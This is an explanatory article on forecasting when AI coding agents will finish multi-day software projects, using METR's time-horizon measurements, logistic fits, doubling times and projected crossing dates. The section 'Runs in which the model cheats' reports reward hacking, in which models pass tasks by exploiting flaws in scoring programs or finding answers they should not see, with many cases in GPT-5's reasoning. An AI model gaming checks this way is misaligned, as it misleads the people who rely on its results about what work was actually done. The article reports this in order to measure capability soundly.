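# Forecasting when AI agents will complete multi-day software projects

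## What is being forecast, and in what units

An AI coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools. The model reads an instruction and writes a command or an edit to a file. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. This loop repeats until the model reports that the job is done or reaches its limit on time or text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known scaffolds.

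Forecasters try to predict when AI agents will complete software projects that take a skilled person days or weeks. Most of these forecasts start from measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes the progress shown on METR's best-known chart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The task length rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

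### Human time and running time

AI progress is usually measured by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Models soon solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Any task, easy or hard, can be measured this way, so METR could put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same chart, although no single benchmark could have tested both. GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two seconds. Six years later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same chance on tasks that take about 50 minutes.

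Human time, meaning how long a task takes a person, is often confused with running time, meaning how long the agent itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running times still make good headlines. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat app. OpenAI counts in "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous agent work. Its figure rose from 0.5 to 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com. These numbers describe how much people use agents. They are a poor guide to how hard the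 work is, because running time also depends on the agent's speed, and a slow agent can spend 30 hours on a job that would take a person an afternoon.

A collection of short tasks does not count as a long task, even if one person would need a long time to finish them all. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of the agent) could split them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

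### Horizon, doubling time and crossing date

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of known length. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong page, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

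An AI agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a particular project therefore helps only if the project belongs to the mixed group.

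The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR has used three task suites: TH1 from March 2025, TH1.1 from January 2026, and TH2, which came with the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When METR (2026) moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose from 138 minutes to 214.

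Doubling time is how long the best available horizon takes to double. If the best agent has a horizon of 3 hours in January and a better one reaches 6 hours in May, the doubling time is four months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days by fitting the whole period since 2019, and 89 days by fitting only the models since 2024.

A crossing date is the date on which a projected trend reaches a chosen task length. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, worked through such a projection in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured by then, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Reaching 20 hours would take two doublings, which put the crossing date shortly after the start of 2027. Cotra already thought her own forecasts from the month before were much too conservative.

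All of this uses human time to measure difficulty, but it is a loose measure. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to rating their difficulty by how long they take people. Second Thoughts cites Natalia Coelho's observation that the best models fail at some tasks that take people under ten minutes while excelling at others that take hours or days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Multi-day tasks are well beyond the 2-to-30-minute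 range, which is a reason for some caution about doubling times that include it.

### Whose hours

For the "skilled person" in the definition, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, asks them to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that this leaves out everyone who tried and failed. These professionals have not worked with the code before, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

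This is fair to the agent, which is also new to the code, but it makes the numbers easy to misread. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmer. At that upper figure, if an engineer who has maintained a payment system for years can add a feature in four hours, a capable newcomer might need 40. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have even odds of completing a feature that takes the engineer four hours.

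The same arithmetic changes the date when the horizon is forecast to reach a target. A manager who says "a week's work" usually means a week for the existing team. If that is the target, the horizon may have to reach ten weeks instead of one, which takes 3.3 more doublings. That adds about ten months at METR's faster doubling time and about 21 months at the slower one.

### The thresholds

Forecasters tend to ask about four lengths, all in working hours.

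| Threshold | Human time | Doublings from the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Work-day | 8 hours | – |
| Work-week | 40 hours | 2.3 |
| Work-month | 167 hours | 2.1 |
| Work-year | 2,000 hours | 3.6 |

The work-month is a twelfth of the work-year, or about 167 working hours. It became a standard target for forecasts after METR's first study in 2025. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025), for example, relayed the projection that by 2030 language models might do a month of human work in a few hours. In working hours, a three-day project is likewise 24 hours, not 72.

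A multi-day project takes a person roughly 16 to 40 hours, or two to five working days. In one METR task described by Marcus, for example, the programmer must write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete the task, according to METR's records.

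The two ends of that range are 1.3 doublings apart, which is four months at the faster doubling time and more than eight at the slower. The range begins at 16 hours, the point above which METR calls measurements on TH1.1 unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

### From a claim to a question

"AI agents can do multi-day software projects" sounds like something that is either true or false. In November 2026 a well-informed person could have defended either answer. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the share of tasks of only four to eight human hours that its agents completed alone, in its own research work, at 35%. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they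 concern different tasks under different rules. Until somebody fixes the rules there is nothing to forecast. At least seven things need settling:

- The kind of task. METR's tasks have mostly been verifiable tasks, whose success a program can check. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses what else sets them apart from ordinary work: they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and they rarely require economy with a scarce resource. Judgement tasks, which lack clear and fast feedback and need a person to assess the result, can go very differently. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found not one of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates. Software work is itself uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs,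 and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.
- The length, and in whose hours: a newcomer's or an expert's.
- The success rate. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of five and a half, or about two and a half doublings. Anyone who wants 99% will find no measurement to forecast, because METR considers that it would take many more tasks than it has.
- Who judges the result. Agents do substantially worse, METR found, when it scores their work as a whole and not by automatic tests. People may also disagree with one another about whether a job was done well, as Lee notes.
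- The cost limit. At list prices the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and at the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, by OpenAI's account. With no ceiling, a success counts even if it costs more than hiring the programmer. The number of attempts belongs under the same heading, since ten runs with only the best one kept are a different feat from one run.
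- Whether people may help. One answered question on the second day can rescue a project.
- Whether unreleased models count. METR's public tracker covers public models, and not all of those. Yet METR's investigators saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had, as Rodriguez reports. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress since late 2025 looks faster once one includes them.

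Suppose, then, that somebody predicts that agents will handle multi-day software projects by the middle of 2027. Either of these questions would be a reasonable way to pin that down:

1. On 30 June 2027, will METR's website give a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours, as its central estimate on its current software suite, for a model that the public can use?
2. On 30 June 2027, will OpenAI's latest published figures have its agents completing at least 80% of its researchers' software tasks of 16 to 40 human hours, at the first attempt, without help and for under $5,000 each, with the researchers as judges and unreleased models included?

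The first question uses METR's rules for anything it doesn't specify, including the scoring, the limits on each run and the ban on human help, so it is easy to write and to settle. The second is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it depends on OpenAI collecting and publishing figures in that form.

The answer to the first question could easily be yes on the same day that the answer to the second is no. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the task lengths inferred from METR's tests are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data. The reverse could also happen, because a model could be good enough for the second question even if METR has published no number for it. METR takes at least a week or two to evaluate a model, skips some models altogether, and publishes only estimates it can defend. The first question therefore also needs a rule for what happens if METR publishes nothing.

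## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays people to do a set of tasks and times them, has the agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. Each step involves choices that can shift the estimate by tens of per cent, and by much more for the longest time horizons, so anyone extending a trend from these estimates needs to know roughly how they were made.

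### Tasks, people and runs

METR built its first suite, TH1, from three collections. Second Thoughts describes the easiest as 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest was RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning problems on which most experts can make progress given a full eight hours. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplied the rest. METR needs this wide range of difficulty because it can locate a model's limit only if the model passes some tasks and fails others.

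Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer, and a program that marks it pass or fail. About four people attempt a typical task, according to Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen. METR averages the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

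METR's staff first test a new model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, capping its time and the amount of text it can process. These roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but they take longer because METR's infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs by hand.

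Six runs on one task give much less information than one run on each of six tasks. Fithian and Nguyen calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures if the runs were independent, but the actual share is 83%. An agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has near the agent's limit.

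### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls as human time, t, rises, and that it does so along a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from 1 hour to 2 lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

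At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

Here is a small invented example, with one task at each of five lengths and six runs per task.

| Human time | Successes out of 6 | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 98% |
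| 1 hour | 5 | 87% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 2% |

With t in hours, the best-fitting values are α = 1.94 and β = 0.97. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power of 1.94/0.97, which is 4 hours, and the 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. Each doubling of human time multiplies this agent's odds of success by 0.38. Real curves can be flatter. GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling multiplies its odds by about 0.57.

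Some tasks in METR's own fit are variants of one another, such as easier and harder versions of the same payment-processing job. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants count as much as three unrelated tasks. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new suite at random from the existing families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time to see how much the horizon varies.

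Nothing in the theory of language models requires a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a website of mathematical programming puzzles, describes the curve as a convenient form and also tries one in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes a human. Success would decay this way if an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. On those puzzles, both curves rank the models in much the same order and give similar horizons. But the exponential curve fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons at about 3.1, whereas the ratio in METR's fit for GPT-5 is 5.5. The choice of curve therefore matters more for forecasts of the 80% horizon than for forecasts of the 50% horizon.

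### From TH1 to TH1.1

By early 2026 the first suite was becoming too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the suite's tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. In January METR replaced the suite with TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Many of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

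The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and used estimates for the others.

METR re-tested 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Its 50% horizons for some of those 14 are below, with 95% intervals in brackets, followed by three later results.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
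|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
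| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |

People often quote these figures without naming the suite. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, quotes a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is the TH1 figure. Within weeks, METR had a TH1.1 figure for the same model that was half an hour longer.

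Changing the task suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not improved. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and it is probably right, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed considerably.

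At the same time, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The software change mattered less, although individual results could differ between the two. On the same TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 minutes under Inspect. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

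On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the penalty had been too strong, it would have made the curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, so correcting it would shorten the horizon. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

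### The top of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, so METR had few failures to estimate its limit from. The interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who told people to take the warnings literally: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the difference was due to noise in the measurement.

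The invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the 64-hour task is removed, so that the longest task takes 16 hours, and a stronger agent succeeds in 6, 6, 5 and 4 of its six attempts at the remaining tasks. The best-fitting curve now gives a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. That figure depends entirely on extrapolating the curve beyond the longest task tested, and different results in one or two of the 16-hour runs would change it a lot.

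METR estimated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media, along with METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added the model to its chart. The model's interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy, because a bootstrap only resamples the tasks METR has and can't show how the model would have done on 40-hour tasks that METR doesn't have.

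### Runs in which the model cheats

Sometimes a model passes a task without doing it, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program or finding the answer where it shouldn't have looked. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

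A few doubtful runs make little difference to the measured horizon of a model in the middle of the scale, but they can change it substantially for a model at the top. Suppose that two of the stronger agent's four successes on the 16-hour task turn out to be cheating, so that 2 of 24 runs are in dispute. The horizon is 26 hours if those runs count as successes, 15 hours if they are left out, and 11 hours if they count as failures.

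The scoring of cheating made a much larger difference in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three robust.

The strict rule, which counts cheating as failure, is reasonable because an employer who asks for a working payment system and gets a program that fools the tests has not received a payment system. But a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, and the rule then understates its ability. Leaving the runs out overstates ability if models cheat mostly when they are stuck, because it removes runs that would otherwise have been failures. A forecast of a published horizon therefore depends partly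 on which of these rules METR will use.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All of this assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think this assumption is where the project went wrong. They consider METR's technical report mostly responsibly written, but say that METR's blog and tweets dropped its careful qualifications and that people online then made even stronger claims. They dismiss, for example, the prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour.

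METR's defence is mainly empirical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR announced TH1, reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR suggested that this is because longer tasks have more steps, and agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

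Fithian and Nguyen's reanalysis tested the assumption directly by estimating each task's difficulty for AI systems from the pattern of passes and failures. Across the whole software suite, that difficulty is strongly linked to human completion time, so METR is right on the main point, but the link doesn't hold for every kind of work. Fithian and Nguyen cite METR's own finding that human time poorly predicted success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

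Within software, the flat stretch that they found between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time should produce a jump in the trend if models gain the same amount of ability every month. Their horizons would climb steadily to about 2 minutes, cross the next four doublings with very little extra ability, and then climb steadily again. The jump should appear around the time of the GPT-4 models, but METR's chart doesn't have one.

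METR's chart doesn't show a jump because its formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty, and so draws a straight line through the flat stretch. Fithian and Nguyen's horizons for six models in the 2-to-15-minute range differ substantially from METR's, in some cases falling outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. When Fithian and Nguyen plotted their estimates of ability directly, rescaled to fit METR's scale, the points landed almost exactly on METR's chart. METR's straight line therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, expressed in minutes, but it is a less accurate record of the length of task that models could complete with a 50% chance of success, at least for the GPT-4 period.

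They question whether every doubling on the chart represents the same amount of progress, but they don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their formula doesn't use release dates, so it can't have produced the trend. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only be good for ranking models. If so, a small increase in score could reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none, and the scores can't be used to answer questions such as whether progress is accelerating. That seems too pessimistic about METR's suite, given how regularly difficulty rises with task length above 30 minutes, but it is a fair worry about task lengths that nobody has tested yet.

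### Small samples and tidy tasks

Witkin objects to METR's human baselines as well as its tasks. He calls the baselines "exceedingly small" and says METR drew them from a biased sample of its own peers, which it was less open about than the tasks. His criticism of their size is hard to deny, since METR has only four attempts per task and mostly has estimates for the longest tasks.

METR reports that most of the people it timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This shows that they are competent, but they could well be faster than the average programmer. METR thinks its times are more likely to overstate than understate how long an expert would take, because its contractors are new to each project. Nobody has shown that these two opposing biases cancel out.

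If all of METR's human times are 50% too long, its horizons are also 50% too long, but the doubling time is unaffected. If the percentage error grows with task length, the doubling time is wrong too. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times affected the doubling time much less than they affected the horizons, but couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks.

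Witkin's argument about the tasks relies heavily on METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. Automatic scoring limits the form an answer can take, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and judgement. Very few of the tasks penalise mistakes. An agent can break something, notice and try again, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's records may not get a second chance. Naam similarly argues that, in benchmarks generally, choosing tasks a machine can mark tends to favour more clearly defined ones.

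METR concedes most of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real economically valuable labour, and it found in its first paper that agents did worse on the messier ones. It replies that horizons in other domains have also grown exponentially, from different starting points, and that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So exponential growth may be general even though the length of the horizon varies by domain. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That view is defensible for the economy as a whole, but less persuasive for well-specified software projects with good tests, which are close to what METR measures.

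### TH2

TH2 has much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, more open-ended ones. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled labour, almost a work-month, to estimate the human time for a single task, and some of those attempts will fail. Kinniment and colleagues discuss estimating difficulty and timing people in the same appendix, and the full title of their post describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

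Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, crediting the technology news site The Information. That is two and a half times the length at which TH1.1 became unreliable. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated from TH1.1. The models still did worse than people on METR's judgement tasks.

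The older data don't cover horizons of a work-week, since TH1.1's tasks went up to only about 30 hours. Fithian and Nguyen, writing the month before TH2 came out, saw no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons will appear to stall there while models keep improving. If it levels off, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from a work-week to a work-month with a fairly modest gain in ability.

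## Fitting a straight trend and reading off a date

The simplest forecast extends a straight line through METR's measurements. The forecaster plots the time horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, using a vertical axis on which every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time, and extending the line to the target horizon gives the crossing date.

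In symbols, the line is

log₂(H) = a + b × t

where H is the 50% horizon and t is the release date in days. Least squares, the usual method, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Since b is the number of doublings per day, the doubling time D is 1/b. Only models that set a record when they came out go into the fit, because the question is about the best available agent. METR counted 17 of its 33 models as record-setters on TH1, and 11 of 14 on TH1.1.

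Four models from 2025 illustrate the arithmetic. Their horizons on TH1.1 were 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February), 121 minutes (o3, 16 April), 214 minutes (GPT-5, 7 August) and 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November). These are 0, 1.01, 1.83 and 2.42 doublings above one hour. The least-squares line through them rises by 0.0083 doublings a day, so the doubling time D is 120 days. Four points are too few for a forecast, but the result falls within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023.

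### From a doubling time to a date

Many forecasters skip the line's height and start from the latest model:

wait = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A 40-hour work-week is 3.33 times as long, or 1.74 doublings. A work-month is 13.9 times as long, or 3.80 doublings. The table uses METR's three doubling times from January 2026 and the 3.6 months (110 days) that press reports gave for METR's November 2026 update.

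| Doubling time | Wait for a work-week | Crossing date | Wait for a work-month | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 155 days | July 2026 | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 110 days | 191 days | August 2026 | 418 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | 228 days | September 2026 | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 340 days | January 2027 | 745 days | February 2028 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast date for work-week tasks by six months and the date for work-month tasks by more than 13 months, because any error in the doubling time is added again with each remaining doubling.

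The 110-day row mixes two suites, taking the 12 hours from TH1.1 and the doubling time from TH2. A more consistent estimate starts from the reported TH2 result that the best models can finish work-week tasks. A work-month is 2.06 doublings beyond that, or 227 days. For a model released in September 2026, this gives April 2027, only a few weeks later than the date in the table.

METR made the same kind of projection in its first paper and got a work-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The formula roughly reproduces this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was then about 50 minutes, so a work-month was 7.6 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, that takes four and a half years, which gives August 2029. The slowest row of the table gives a date 18 months earlier with almost the same doubling time, because by February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was well ahead of the old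 trend.

### What has to stay the same

The formula only works if each doubling takes as long as the last. If doublings get faster or slower, the predicted dates will be too late or too early, and the error will be larger for more distant targets.

Extending the trend also assumes that longer tasks involve the same kind of work as shorter ones. TH1.1 stopped at about 30 hours, so extending a line through its results to 167 hours treats a month-long project as a scaled-up version of a day-long one. This may be roughly right for porting a large program to another language, where the goal stays fixed. It is much less obvious for a project in which the programmer discovers in the second week that the first week's plan was wrong.

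Models get better because AI companies add computing power, researchers and ideas each year, and release date is a proxy for these inputs. A forecaster who projects the line to 2028 therefore also assumes that the inputs will keep growing at about the rate they did while METR was collecting the data.

The measurements also have to be comparable, and it is easy to break this assumption by accident. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days apart. Calculating the doubling time between them with GPT-5's TH1.1 figure of 214 minutes gives 104 days. Using its better-known TH1 figure of 138 minutes gives 76 days, and the difference comes entirely from comparing results from two different task suites.

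Even on a single suite, errors in estimated human time can change the trend's slope if they are larger for some tasks than for others. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes with human estimates of how long each would take, and again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time. METR suggests that the annotators may have underestimated how long outside contractors would need for the easier fixes. That would make the early models' horizons too short and the growth since then appear too fast.

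### Starting from the line or from the latest model

Projecting from a fitted line and projecting from a single model can give different dates, even with the same doubling time. The line through the four 2025 models reaches 9 hours on 5 February 2026, but METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. With a 120-day doubling time for both, the line reaches the work-week in late October 2026, and a projection from Claude Opus 4.6 reaches it in early September, seven weeks sooner.

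Starting from the latest model assumes that its whole three-hour lead over the trend is real and permanent, while staying on the line assumes that the lead is noise or the result of a lucky release that later models won't build on. This model's confidence interval is too wide to show which assumption is right.

One reason to lean towards the line is that people tend to redo their forecasts when a model sets a surprising record, and surprising records are more likely than ordinary results to be inflated by measurement error. A forecaster who restarts from each new record will therefore predict dates that are too early on average, even with the right doubling time. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the fit as a fifth point is a reasonable compromise. The doubling time drops from 120 days to 109, and the forecast date for work-week tasks moves to the start of September. But these changes also show how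 much one noisy measurement can affect a short series.

The gap is much wider for the 196-day doubling time. A line that starts from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and doubles every 196 days reaches only four and a half hours by February 2026. It reaches the work-week in October 2027, nine months later than in the table. The table's last row therefore combines the slow historical pace with a starting point that pace would not have produced. The row makes sense as a forecast that progress jumped ahead and will now return to its old speed, but the long-run trend alone gives the later date.

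An error in the line's height shifts the forecast date by less than its size might suggest, because the axis is logarithmic. METR argued in its first paper that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would still be completing many tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 23 months at the pace METR had measured.

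For nearer targets, though, the height of the line can matter more than its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 131 days per doubling, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the work-month date by 50 days, while a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon shifts it by 157 days. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make every date in the 131-day row seven to ten weeks earlier.

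### The doubling times on offer

METR's data are public, so others have also fitted trends to them. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written soon after GPT-5 came out, compares the pace of progress in 2025 with that of earlier years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at 2025 again, including models from the end of that year. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same approach to a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, using language models' estimates of how long each problem would take a person.

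| Source | Measured on | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first paper | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |
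| Greenblatt, August 2025 | METR's suite | 2024 | about 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | METR's suite | January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| Redwood Research | METR's suite | 2025 | about 3.5 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | about 5 months |
| METR's November 2026 update, from press reports | TH2 | to November 2026 | about 3.6 months |

METR's correction of March 2026 should lengthen its short-window figures from January somewhat.

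*WeirdML Time Horizons* calls its five-month doubling time fairly consistent with METR's seven months. Its data start in 2023, so METR's figures since 2023 are a better comparison. Five months is about 152 days, which is within METR's TH1.1 interval for that period and somewhat longer than the central estimate.

### A long window or a recent one

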